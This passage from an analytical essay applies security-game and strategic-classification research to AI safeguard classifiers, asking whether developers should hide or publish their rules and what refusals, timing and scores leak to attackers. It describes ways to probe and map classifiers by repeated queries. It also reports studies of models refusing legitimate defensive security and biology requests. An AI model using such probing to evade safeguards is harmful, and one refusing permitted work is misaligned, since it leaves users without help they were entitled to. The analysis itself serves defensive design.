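Suppose instead that what the attacker sees is right 99 percent of the time. If he is certain that the developer always reviews carefully, he will attribute any sign of skimping to the 1 percent error and stay away regardless. The developer could then skimp and earn 3. The attacker can foresee this, so he has no reason to believe the promise to review every account, however small the chance of error.

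Van Damme and Hurkens answered in 1997 that the leader keeps her advantage if she can use mixed strategies. In this game, the developer would review carefully 99 percent of the time and skimp the other 1 percent. A sign of skimping is then as likely to be real as to be an error, so the attacker is willing to attack about half the times he sees one. That is just enough to stop the developer from skimping more often. The developer earns 1.99, so the error lowers its payoff by 0.01 instead of 1.

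Real attackers are unlikely to randomise so exactly, and Bagwell's pessimistic equilibrium still exists. But the example shows that claiming a safeguard never lapses can be a bad way to deter people, because someone who believes the claim completely has no reason to react to evidence against it.

### An attacker who watches for a short time

An attacker who can't read c may be able to estimate it by watching the defender's checks. In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia assume that he watches k times and treats the frequencies he sees as the true ones. In the two-area game, he then attacks A if he saw it checked less than two-thirds of the time, and B if he saw A checked more often than that.

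After one observation, the attacker attacks the area he didn't see the developer checking. The developer's expected loss is 1.5c² + 6(1 − c)², which is lowest at c = 0.8. The table gives the best plan for other numbers of observations.

| Observations | Loss at c = 0.67 | Loss at c = 0.8 | Best c | Loss at best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
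| 10 | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Knows c exactly | 1.01 | 1.2 | just over 0.67 | 1.00 |

The plan that is best against a fully informed attacker does badly against less informed ones. At c = 0.67, an attacker who has made a hundred observations still has almost a 50% chance of underestimating the coverage of A, and if he does, he attacks A, the more harmful area. The developer can fix most of this problem by checking for A a little more often.

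Blum and colleagues prove that Kim and colleagues' cautious assumption of full observation is safe in zero-sum games. There, a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker never does worse against a less informed one. She also does almost as well as if she had planned for his exact number of observations. If she has m guards who can each cover d targets, the difference is at most of the order of

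√(ln(mdk) / k)

This result describes the trend as observations increase. With one guard, one target each and 100 observations, the bound in the proof is still about 0.45 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. It falls to about 0.06 at 10,000 observations.

The guarantee fails when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, as in the two-area game. Blum and colleagues give an example in which planning for a fully informed attacker lowers the defender's payoff by almost half a point, however many observations the attacker makes. They consider the restriction to zero-sum games mild because several deployed patrol systems use them, whereas Korzhyk and colleagues say that the applications they describe are not zero-sum. The zero-sum assumption seems doubtful for AI, because someone who wants to show off a jailbreak gains about as much from a harmless output as from a dangerous one, while the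 developer loses more from the dangerous one.

A complicated defence can also mislead an observer for a long time. In another of Blum and colleagues' constructions, adapted here to an attacker who watches five times, the defender picks at random each time from ten patterns, each covering half of 252 targets. Whichever patterns the attacker sees, at least one target is in none of them. He concludes that this target is unguarded and attacks it, though the defender covers it half the time.

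In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker who starts with a belief about the defence and updates it after each observation. They found that watching longer can hurt him, even in a zero-sum game. In their example, two targets are worth 1 and 0.99. After one observation, he attacks the target he didn't see protected, and the defender can limit her loss to 0.497. After two, he often sees each target protected once and attacks the slightly more valuable one. She can prepare for this by protecting that target more, which reduces her loss to 0.469.

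They also simulated random games with payoffs from −100 to 100 to measure how much a defender loses by misjudging how long the attacker watches. If he watched once and she planned for ten observations, she lost 21 points compared with the best plan. If he watched ten times and she planned for one, she lost 41. When she planned for a fully informed attacker, she lost 49 points in the first case and 26 in the second. A defender who has to guess should therefore guess high. Plans that allowed for limited watching also did better in tests with data from Los Angeles airport, which had eight terminals and one canine unit.

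These attackers learned slowly, however, because each started by default with a belief in equal coverage that counted for as much as 55 observations. Ten real observations barely changed that belief. The attackers therefore resembled the one in the two-area game who assumes even coverage, and the defender knew this. When they started instead from a sensible guess at the defender's strategy, the defender gained less from planning for limited observation, but still gained something.

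Some people may hold on to such a belief even when they have better information. In 2010 Pita and colleagues designed a defence for attackers who, with little to go on, lean towards treating all options as equally likely, which psychologists describe as anchoring. Suppose that an attacker in the two-area game puts weight w on even coverage and the rest on the true c:

perceived c = w/2 + (1 − w)c

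He goes to B only if this exceeds 2/3. With w = 0.2, the developer has to raise c to about 0.71 to persuade him, which increases its loss from 1 to 1.06. At w = 4/9, it would have to raise c to 0.8, for a loss of 1.2. For larger w, the developer does better to let him attack A and guard it heavily. At w = 0.5, it can check for A just under 83 percent of the time and he will still attack A, for a loss of 1. Once w is above 2/3, he attacks A however high c is, so the developer can check only for A and lose nothing.

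So the bias hurts the developer when it is mild but helps when it is strong. An and colleagues object that a defender has to set such weights by hand, and in this example a small error in w near 4/9 changes which area the defender should want the attacker to choose.

Observing a defence also takes resources. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, An, Brown and colleagues model an attacker who decides after each observation whether another is worth the resources. If observing took none, he would continue until he knew the defender's strategy, and the defender would do best to plan for a fully informed attacker.

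### Seeing some moves and never others

Outsiders can repeatedly observe some parts of a defence but can't see others. Customers notice if a company closes accounts, for example, but can't tell how carefully its staff read the conversations first. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) divides the actions of the leader (here, the defender) into groups. The follower (the attacker) can tell which group an action belongs to but can't distinguish actions within a group.

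The leader can build a reputation for how often she uses each group of actions that the follower can't tell apart. Within a group, she will choose whichever action suits her best because the follower can't see which one she chose, and he knows this. In Conitzer's worked example, she has four actions. She earns 2 if the follower can't tell any of them apart, 3.5 if he can only tell one pair from the other, and 6.5 if he can tell all four apart.

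In the two-area game, users may notice that the system has run a thorough check without knowing whether it was for A or B. They would then have no reason to believe the developer's announced 67 percent rate, and the developer's loss would return to 1.2. An audit of the logs would make the two checks distinguishable again.

Conitzer proves that a partial audit may not bring a proportionate share of the benefit. In some games, commitment loses nearly all its value if the follower cannot distinguish just two actions. In others, it keeps nearly all its value even if the follower can only tell two groups of actions apart. In randomly generated games, dividing the actions into two groups secured most of the value. That is mildly encouraging for simple audits, although random payoffs may not resemble those of a developer and its attackers.

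An attacker may also glimpse the particular draw that decides his own case, which is more dangerous than knowing the odds. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) gives two ways this can happen: he may see whether a target is guarded as he approaches it, or an insider may tell him. Suppose that an attacker in the two-area game knows c and also learns, with probability ℓ, which check his request will get. If he learns it, he attacks the other area and always succeeds. The developer's loss is

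1.5c + 6ℓ(1 − c)

If ℓ is below 1/4, the developer should keep c just over 2/3, and it loses about 1 + 2ℓ. If ℓ is higher, it should stop randomising and always check for A, at a loss of 1.5. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that randomising is useless in computer networks in the extreme case where attackers always see the current draw.

### Choosing what the attacker sees

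So far, what the attacker sees has depended on luck or effort, but a defender can also choose it by sending messages or making false claims. Conitzer shows that in games like his, where the attacker knows all the payoffs, a defender who knows what each message says gains nothing from sending them. Messages can help a defender who knows something that the attacker doesn't.

Rabinovich and colleagues built a security game on this idea in 2015. The defender has private information and commits to a public rule for how much of it to disclose.

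Suppose a developer has retrained its classifier for A. The developer knows whether the retraining worked, while the attacker knows only that half of such attempts work. If he attacks and the retraining worked, the classifier catches him and he loses 1. If it failed, he gains 3 and the developer loses 6. If the developer says nothing, the attacker expects to gain 1, so he attacks, and the developer's expected loss is 3. If the developer always reports the truth, he attacks only after failures, and the developer's expected loss is still 3.

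The developer does better by announcing success whenever it succeeds and also after slightly fewer than one failure in three. An attacker who hears the announcement knows such announcements are true just over three times in four, so he expects to lose slightly by attacking and stays away. He attacks only when he hears nothing, which happens about a third of the time, and the developer's expected loss falls to about 2.

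The rule works only if the developer keeps to it. After a failure, the developer would always prefer to announce success, and if attackers expect it to, the announcement carries no information and the loss returns to 3. Following the rule also means sometimes telling customers and regulators that a classifier works when it doesn't. A company could avoid lying by publishing only whether the classifier passed a test that all good versions and about a third of bad ones pass. An auditor could check this selective disclosure, but it would still tell readers less than the full result.

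A developer could also lie about its strategy. Zhuang and Bier (2010) studied why defenders against terrorism might prefer secrecy or deception to disclosure. In the two-area game, the developer could announce that it checks for A 67 percent of the time but check only for B. Attackers who believed the announcement would go to B, and the system would catch them all. Those who discovered the truth would attack A, and each would cost the developer a loss of 6. If a share r of attackers found out, the expected loss per attacker would be 6r, which is lower than the loss of 1 from an honest announcement only if r is below 1/6.

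Saying nothing is safer than lying. Hiding a plan to check only for A worked better than publishing as long as fewer than two-thirds of attackers knew or guessed the plan and the rest assumed even coverage. If a lie comes out, the company also loses the benefit of announcements that attackers believe. Attackers who understand the company's incentives would expect the lie from the start, so deception can last in equilibrium only if they are unsure about something, such as whether the retraining worked or what the company stands to lose.

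### What carries over to AI safeguards

The two-area payoffs are invented, and the games come mostly from work on airports, ports and patrols. Two recent models for AI, by Kim and colleagues and by Majumdar and Chavan, assume that attackers see the defender's strategy. Applying the partial-observation results to a real safeguard therefore involves judging which kind of attacker it faces.

Attackers can make many observations of a classifier that answers every request with a verdict. The automated attack that Davies and colleagues ran on commercial classifiers used only these verdicts. A developer should plan such a classifier as if attackers knew its rules, and should leave a margin, because the plan that was exactly right for a perfectly informed attacker did poorly against one who had made a hundred observations. Attackers also pool what they learn. If fifty people each post the results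 of two observations, everyone who reads the posts has a hundred.

Attackers can observe account monitoring far less often, because each attempt may get an account closed. Models in which attackers watch only briefly fit this case best, and hiding the rules can help substantially here. An and colleagues' simulations suggest that a developer should still overestimate what attackers have learned. But monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it. A developer can announce that it monitors accounts, and even how often it closes them, without saying what triggers a review.

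The largest gains in the two-area game came from attackers who assumed even coverage, but few serious attackers on AI models are likely to make that mistake. Developers say openly that they put their strongest safeguards around biological and chemical weapons, and the times Davies published are consistent with this. An attacker who has read these sources will guess where the checks are. A developer could exploit ignorance about smaller matters, such as how it divides its checks among subjects within biology, but it would first need evidence of what attackers believe.

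Without such evidence, the developer in the example can choose c = 0.8 and lose 1.2 whatever the attacker has seen or believes, as long as he can't see the individual draws. It would lose 1.0 by announcing a rate just over 2/3 to attackers who believed it and chose perfectly. It would lose nothing by hiding a plan to check only for A from attackers who all assumed even coverage, but 1.5 if they guessed the plan.

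## Hidden rules and honest users who adapt to them

Honest users, like attackers, learn about safeguards and respond to them. If a classifier blocks a biologist's question, she may reword it, explain why she needs the answer, or try another company's model. Her chance of choosing the right response depends on how much she knows about the rule that stopped her.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of behaviour since about 2011 under the name strategic classification. A designer sets a rule that sorts people by what they present, and people change what they present to pass, which takes money or effort. In the usual example, a bank decides on loans, and an applicant may open extra credit cards to improve her score, although they make her no more likely to repay. Most of this work treats the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the designer publishes the rule and everyone adjusts to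 it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* what happens when the designer hides the rule and people have to guess it.

### What a hidden bar does to people who deserve to pass

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. People at 5 or above deserve to pass, and anyone can raise their score by up to 1 point. If the designer publishes a passing score of 5, everyone between 4 and 5 raises their score and passes, so 10 percent of people pass who shouldn't. If she publishes a passing score of 6, people between 5 and 6 raise their scores and pass, while nobody below 5 can reach 6. She makes no errors, but those between 5 and 6 have to put in effort that shouldn't be necessary.

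Now she keeps the bar at 6 but hides it, and people believe it is 5. Those between 5 and 6 think they already pass, so they don't adjust, and they fail. Those between 4 and 5 raise their scores to 5 and also fail, as they should. The designer misjudges 10 percent of people, all of whom deserve to pass.

Ghalme and colleagues call this loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

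Here f is the designer's rule, f̂ is the rule people believe in, and err(f, f̂) is the share of people the designer misjudges when they adjust to f̂. In the example, the price is 10% − 0 = 10%.

In their model, people work out f̂ from examples, such as the profiles of friends and whether the bank approved them. In Germany, a campaign did this with real credit scores, collecting data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit agency Schufa.

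A nearly correct guess about the bar can cause as much error as a bad one, because people raise their scores only as far as they think they must. If everyone believes the bar is 5.9 when it is 6, they are wrong about only 1 percent of the original scores. But those just below 5.9 raise their scores only to 5.9, and those between 5.9 and 6 do nothing, so all the deserving people between 5 and 6 still fail. Guessing slightly too high causes much less error. If people believe the bar is 6.1, only those between 5 and 5.1 give up, and the error is 1 percent.

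Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever

P(E) > 2 · err(f, f)

where E is the group of people who pass if the rule is public and fail if it is hidden. Some of them may be undeserving people whom the published rule would have passed by mistake, but these can't outnumber that rule's total errors. If E is more than twice as large as those errors, hiding the rule fails more deserving people than it corrects mistakes.

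Secrecy can also reduce the error from a badly chosen rule, for as long as people misjudge the rule. If the designer had set the bar at 5 and people believed it was 6, the undeserving people between 4 and 5 would give up, and her error would fall from 10 percent to zero.

A designer who knew what people believed could do better still. If she were sure they believed the bar was 5, she could set it at 5.01. The undeserving would stop at 5 and fail, and she would misjudge only the 0.1 percent of people between 5 and 5.01. But if people then learned the real bar, almost 10 percent would pass undeservedly. Ghalme and colleagues show that a designer who can predict people's responses can learn a good rule from data much as if she had published it. They doubt that many designers can make such predictions, since hiding the rule from users also leaves the designer unsure what they will do.

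They tested this on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, simulating how applicants would change six features, such as the number of credit inquiries. When each applicant learned from only a few examples, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the deserving applicants who would have passed a published rule failed the hidden one. With 4,096 examples, hiding the rule still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The number of examples an applicant sees depends on whom she knows. One applicant would have got her loan if she had left her profile alone, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her profile and was refused too.

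The loss can also persist when the designer keeps changing the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the designer's guaranteed limit on mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ describes the weighting, which is a factor of ten at γ = 0.9. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary losses could be much smaller.

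### When uncertainty helps the designer

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) compare publishing a rule in full, releasing part of the truth about it, and saying nothing. For rules that set a threshold on a single score, they prove that full publication minimises the number of deserving people who fail, and that saying nothing never lets in more undeserving people than full publication does. For safeguards, this means that publishing the rule minimises false positives, where honest users are blocked, while keeping it secret lets through no more misuse than publishing it would.

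In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 2, only people at 1.9 or above deserve to pass, and people will put in up to one point of effort to raise their score if that ensures they pass. The best published bar is 2. Everyone above 1 then raises their score to 2, and the designer judges only 55 percent of people correctly. Suppose instead that people think the bar is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Reaching 2 rather than 1.8 adds only 0.1 to their chance of passing, so it is worthwhile only for those who start above 1.9. If the designer sets the bar at 2 and discloses nothing more, the designer makes no errors.

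In other cases the designer does best by revealing some information. Cohen and colleagues use such a case in a proof, adapted here to the scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the designer must use a bar of 5⅔, and passing is again worth one point of effort. If she publishes the bar, people between 4⅔ and 5 pass undeservedly. If she says nothing, and people think the bar is equally likely to be 5⅔ or too high to reach, they will spend at most half a point, so deserving people below about 5.17 fail. But she can truthfully rule out some of the higher bars until people give 5⅔ a probability of two-thirds. They will then spend up to two-thirds of a point, so exactly the deserving people pass.

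This requires knowing people's beliefs precisely, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best information to release is computationally intractable when those beliefs can take any form. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the designer chooses the rule together with a published range of possible rules. Anthropic did something loosely similar when it announced a wider safety margin for Fable 5 without giving the threshold, though it gave no sign that it had calculated how users would respond.

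Uncertainty can also help when the rule is public. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers a population in which half the people are qualified and the rest can make themselves look qualified, with effort equal to half the value of passing. Under any rule without randomness, the designer is right only half the time, because every unqualified person who could pass by faking will do so. She does better if she announces that she will pass everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Faking then isn't worth the effort, and she is right 75 percent of the time.

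Like an announced checking rate, this works only if the designer keeps her promise, so Braverman and Garg suggest making the test itself noisier. If unqualified people look qualified half the time by chance, a fixed rule also achieves 75 percent without relying on a promise. In other examples, noise also evens out the rule's accuracy between two groups, one of which can fake more easily.

These results support randomness more than secrecy. Braverman and Garg call secrecy impractical because information leaks and the public increasingly wants to see the rules. The results also apply poorly to chatbots, since a safeguard that randomly allowed half of all requests about nerve agents would be useless, particularly if users could resend a request.

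### When some of the people mean harm

A bank that wrongly approves a loan loses some money, which is about as serious as wrongly refusing one, but for an AI developer, one harmful answer can be far worse than many wrongly refused requests. Attackers may also be better at disguising their requests than honest users are at clarifying theirs. Suppose that in the first example everyone who scores below 5 is an attacker and can raise their score by 2 points, while honest users can still raise theirs by only 1.

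| Bar | What people know | Attackers let through | Honest users blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Everyone knows it | 10% | 0 |
| 6 | Everyone believes it is 5 | 0 | 10% |
| 6 | Attackers know it, honest users believe it is 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | Everyone knows it | 0 | 10% |

If a harmful answer is a hundred times as bad as a false positive, hiding a bar of 6 is better than publishing it unless more than 99 percent of attackers learn where it is. But publishing a bar of 7 matches the best result that hiding a bar of 6 can achieve, even if every attacker knows the bar.

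The comparison changes if attackers can raise their scores by any amount, as someone with a universal jailbreak more or less can. They could pass any published threshold, but a hidden one would still stop those who guessed wrong. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a developer whose safeguard is easy to fool.

Secrecy does the most damage in the third row, and real safeguards may often fit that case. Attackers can spend time learning the boundary and share what they find, whereas a student with one blocked question usually gives up or guesses.

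Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful, which the table ignores. A loan is worth just as much to an applicant who gamed the rules to get it, but an attacker who rewords a weapons question until it really is chemistry homework gets only help with homework. Publishing a rule is fairly safe when evading it makes the answer less useful, but dangerous when attackers can change how a request looks to the classifier without changing the help they get.

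### Biologists and security staff

Security staff have this problem every day because defending a system involves much of the same work as attacking it. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes a study of 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, although all had a legitimate purpose. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 percent about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

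The study's paper, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), found that models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. Some of the difference may come from what these requests asked for, since a question about a payload is often riskier than one about a log file. The models also refused students more often if they explained that they were on the defending team. The paper suggests that models treat such explanations as a sign of a jailbreak attempt. Like the loan applicant who changed her profile and lost her loan, these students adjusted to a rule they had guessed wrong.

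A better published policy would not have helped these users much, since probably nobody decided that mentioning one's team should count against a request. The models learned the pattern in training. Developers can publish such a rule only after measuring how their own systems behave, and telling users which words to avoid would help attackers as much as honest users.

Hidden rules are even harder to learn when they change. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains in Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026) that guardrails can differ from one day to the next. Some of this could be ordinary variation in a model's answers, but users can't tell. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense, another researcher quoted in the article, prefers open models that he runs himself, so at least some skilled users respond to unpredictable safeguards by leaving. A moving-target defence makes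 what honest users have learned out of date, as well as what attackers have learned.

Biologists also have to guess at the rules. An anonymous biologist writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* complained that Fable 5's launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and thought it plausible that a history of interest in biology would be enough to get every question refused. This is an opinion piece by a critic of the company, and the suspicion about account history may be wrong. But a scientist who believes it may stop asking questions that the model would have answered, just as people in the example gave up when they thought they couldn't meet the bar. If a notice names the policy area, she learns that biology was the problem, but not what she could change.

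Rewording a blocked question can also make an honest scientist look guilty. In September 2026 Anthropic reported closing the accounts of researchers who had disguised their location and the purpose of their work. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one of them wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. The company couldn't determine whether the researchers meant harm, but it acted because they had combined sensitive work with concealment. Using false locations goes well beyond rewording. Still, when users know less about what a safeguard accepts, more harmless people will try several versions of a question, and such attempts become weaker evidence of bad intent.

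A developer can spare users the guessing by openly refusing a whole subject. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic's newest models refuse all biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. This resembles the published bar of 7. A vaccine researcher knows the model will refuse such questions and can take her work elsewhere, but she loses the model's help.

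Developers can also judge people by something that honest users can show easily and attackers can't. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give verified security professionals a model with fewer restrictions. Anyone can claim in a prompt to be a defender, but knowing that a company requires proof of employment doesn't help an attacker get that proof. The companies can therefore publish the entry requirements at little risk, even if they keep the classifier's threshold secret. An attacker could still steal a verified account, and people without an employer to vouch for them, including many students and independent researchers, would still have to guess at the hidden rules.

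## What refusals and error messages reveal

A safeguard has to act on requests to be useful, and nearly every time it acts, the user can see some effect. Honest users each see only a few replies, so they have to guess at a hidden rule. Someone who probes the safeguard, sending requests to learn what triggers it, can collect as many replies as the service allows. A developer that hides its classifier therefore still has to decide how much each reply reveals.

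### The signals in a reply

The table lists signals that users of a commercial model may notice when a safeguard acts. Most of these signals exist because honest people need them.

| Signal | What it gives away | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Which side of the line this request falls on | Every user whose request fails |
| Form of the refusal | Whether the model declined or a classifier stopped it | Companies whose products must handle the two differently |
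| Error code | That the request failed a check on its input | Programmers correcting a faulty request |
| Policy area and explanation | Which set of rules applied | Users deciding whether to reword, appeal or go elsewhere |
| An answer cut off midway | That the trouble appeared only once the model was answering | Nobody |
| Switch to another model | That a classifier acted, and often which one | Users who need to know which model answered |
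| Response time | How much work the system did | Nobody |
| Score | How far the request lies from the line | Engineers looking for mistakes |

Developers can change how much these signals disclose. In September 2025 Anthropic told programmers that a classifier's refusal came with no message and that they should write their own message. A year later Anthropic was sending the policy area and a sentence of explanation with most refusals. This helps a biologist understand why her question was refused. It also confirms to an attacker which classifier blocked him, though he could usually guess that from his own request.

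Hiding one signal often achieves little because another reveals the same information. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. A user who saw only the name of the answering model could therefore work out the policy area. Similarly, if a customer asks for the whole answer at once and has a second model as a backup, Anthropic leaves out any text the first model produced before it was stopped. But the usage record still shows how much text that was, because the customer pays for it.

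Some replies are hard to interpret. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a block may have nothing to do with what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also says that the company is refining its safeguards partly by using "trust signals" from each account. If verdicts differ between accounts, as OpenAI's can, each verdict is weaker evidence about the rule than it would be if the same rule applied to everyone.

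Response time is the signal that developers are most likely to overlook. When a second Claude model takes over before the first has produced any text, the wait for the first word includes the failed attempt, so a slow start would suggest a switch even without the label. Systems that save computing power by doing less work on easy requests generally have this problem. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 survey, describes a service that speeds up its answers by drafting several words at a time and keeping those that pass a check. The survey reports that an observer could identify a user's query with over 90 percent accuracy from the size and grouping of the data packets. That leak concerned users' queries and not safeguards, but a fast check that sends only suspicious requests to a slower one also makes the amount of work depend on the content.

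### How much one reply is worth

Suppose a system allows requests below a secret threshold and blocks those above it, and the threshold could be at any of 1,024 positions on a scale. An attacker who tests the middle position learns which half contains the threshold. By repeating this on the remaining half, the attacker can find the threshold in ten questions if the replies are truthful, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Testing positions one after another would take about 500 questions on average. Making the scale a thousand times finer would add only ten questions to the halving method.

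A reply that can take r different forms carries at most log₂ r bits of information, so a bare verdict of allowed or blocked carries at most one bit. Anthropic's system can also block a request either before the answer starts or partway through, and can name one of five policy areas or none. Its replies therefore have thirteen possible forms and carry up to 3.7 bits. The extra bits wouldn't shorten the search in the example, because they concern which rules applied and when. A score would shorten the search to one question if it showed, for instance, that a request lay 217 positions below the line.

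A verdict is worth a full bit only if the attacker can't predict it. If he expects a block with probability q, the verdict is worth

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

At the 0.1 percent refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for, h(0.001) is about 0.011 bits, so an honest user would need nearly 90 requests to learn as much as an attacker can from one well-chosen question. Her information would also be spread over every subject she asked about. An attacker who chooses his questions efficiently is blocked about half the time, which makes him easy to distinguish from an honest user. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on a timing leak in AI services, relies on the same contrast. Each probe of that leak reveals at most a few bits, and the secrets worth stealing contain far more, so a thief has to send many probes, which ordinary customers don't do.

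### Counting queries against a whole classifier

A real classifier weighs many features of a request at once, not just one, and an attacker can change any of them. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how many queries the attacker needs in that case. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek thought was rarely true.

Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. He can ask about any other message and see the verdict. He also has an ideal message in mind, for a spammer the one that would sell the most, and every change to it costs him something:

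a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message he sends, xᵢ* is its value in the ideal message, and aᵢ is how much he minds changing it. Of the messages that pass, he wants the one he minds sending least, or one he minds at most k times as much, rather than a complete map of the classifier. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable, or k-learnable in the second case, if the number of questions he must ask grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the number instead doubled with each added feature, the search would soon become impractical.

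Their main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Most spam filters of the time worked this way. If the features can take any value, an attacker can get as close as he likes to the passing message that differs least from the one he wants to send. The number of questions for each feature depends mainly on how many digits of precision he wants, much as in the example with 1,024 positions. At ten questions each, a thousand features would take about 10,000 questions.

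If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word appears, learning the rule is much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But they also proved that when all changes count equally, an attacker can use a manageable number of questions to find a message that passes with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. So even if the weights of such a filter stay secret, the secrecy may give its owner little protection.

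They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from a short list. The table gives the median number of questions he needed.

| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
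| The 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

Naive Bayes and maximum entropy are two ways of choosing a linear filter's weights. More than half the time, the attacker found a message that needed at most 17 percent more changes than the best possible one, and he never needed more than 50 percent extra. The worst run took about 6.5 million questions. He never found a starting point in 16 percent of the runs against the first filter and 28 percent against the second, and the medians leave these runs out. Lowd and Meek expected that he would usually succeed if he started from a different pair of messages. They also thought that someone who understood spam could manage with far fewer questions, because they had designed their method to be easy to analyse, not efficient.

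Some rules are hard to discover by testing messages. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that allows exactly two messages and blocks everything else. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every combination, and with 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion. Like a password, the rule is safe because it blocks a nearly correct guess just as it blocks a completely wrong one, but this also makes it useless as a filter for honest mail.

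The theorems don't directly cover safeguard classifiers for language models, which aren't linear in the words they read. The probe in Anthropic's newer design is linear in the model's activations, but an attacker can't set those one by one. Lowd and Meek concede that it is an idealisation to assume an attacker can construct any instance. They left open how well their results hold up when a classifier is noisy or its owner retrains it often.

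### An error message that exposed encrypted messages

At about the same time, cryptographers learned how much one bit of information can reveal when an attacker can obtain it repeatedly. Many secure communication standards encrypted messages in fixed-size blocks, so the sender had to pad the last block. After decryption, the receiver checked whether the padding was valid. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that an outsider who can repeatedly learn the result of this check can read an intercepted message without the key.

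With eight-byte blocks, the attacker needs about a thousand tries per block on average. Guessing a whole block at once would mean choosing among 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. He needs far fewer tries because the check lets him confirm his guesses one byte at a time, and the system's strength depends on never giving such hints. He doesn't have to find the key or any weakness in the cipher itself.

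Protocols leaked the result in different ways. Under the standard for secure browsing on early mobile phones, the receiver sent an explicit, unencrypted warning and kept the session open, because phones had too little computing power to set up new sessions often. The internet standard IPsec specified that the receiver should discard a bad message without replying and log it. Vaudenay thought an attacker might still learn the same bit from the receiver's silence or from how the log's auditor responded.

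TLS, the standard that protects web traffic, did better almost by accident. A padding error ended the session, so an attacker lost the source of replies at the first wrong guess. The attacker had one chance in 256 of learning the last byte of a block and one in about 65,000 of learning the last two. Vaudenay called such a source a "bomb oracle", because it either answers or explodes. A chatbot that closed an account at the first blocked request would be a bomb oracle too. In the example with 1,024 positions, an attacker with a single account would have to approach the line one position at a time from the allowed side, which could take 1,023 questions instead of ten.

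Several attempted repairs failed because they strengthened the wrong part. Encrypting everything twice, for example, didn't stop the receiver from revealing whether the padding was valid, so a similar attack still worked. Vaudenay proposed reordering the checks so that the receiver first verifies that the message comes unaltered from someone who holds the key, and checks the padding only if it does. Every tampered message then gets the same rejection.

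An AI company can't fully copy this remedy, because attackers are customers with valid accounts and the company has to read their messages to decide which to reject. It can still make rejections from different layers look alike and take equally long, though this leaves honest users less well informed. As with the ciphers, a stronger classifier doesn't remove the leak, but it may make each verdict less useful to an attacker.

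### An email filter whose scores got out

Attackers can learn about a filter faster from its scores than from its verdicts, and a company can disclose those scores unintentionally. Proofpoint's filter for company email wrote a spam score into each message's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. On 30 March 2020 the US government's catalogue of software flaws listed the scores as a vulnerability. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), anyone who collected the scores could build a copy of the filter's model, study it, and use what they learned to write emails that the real filter would score favourably.

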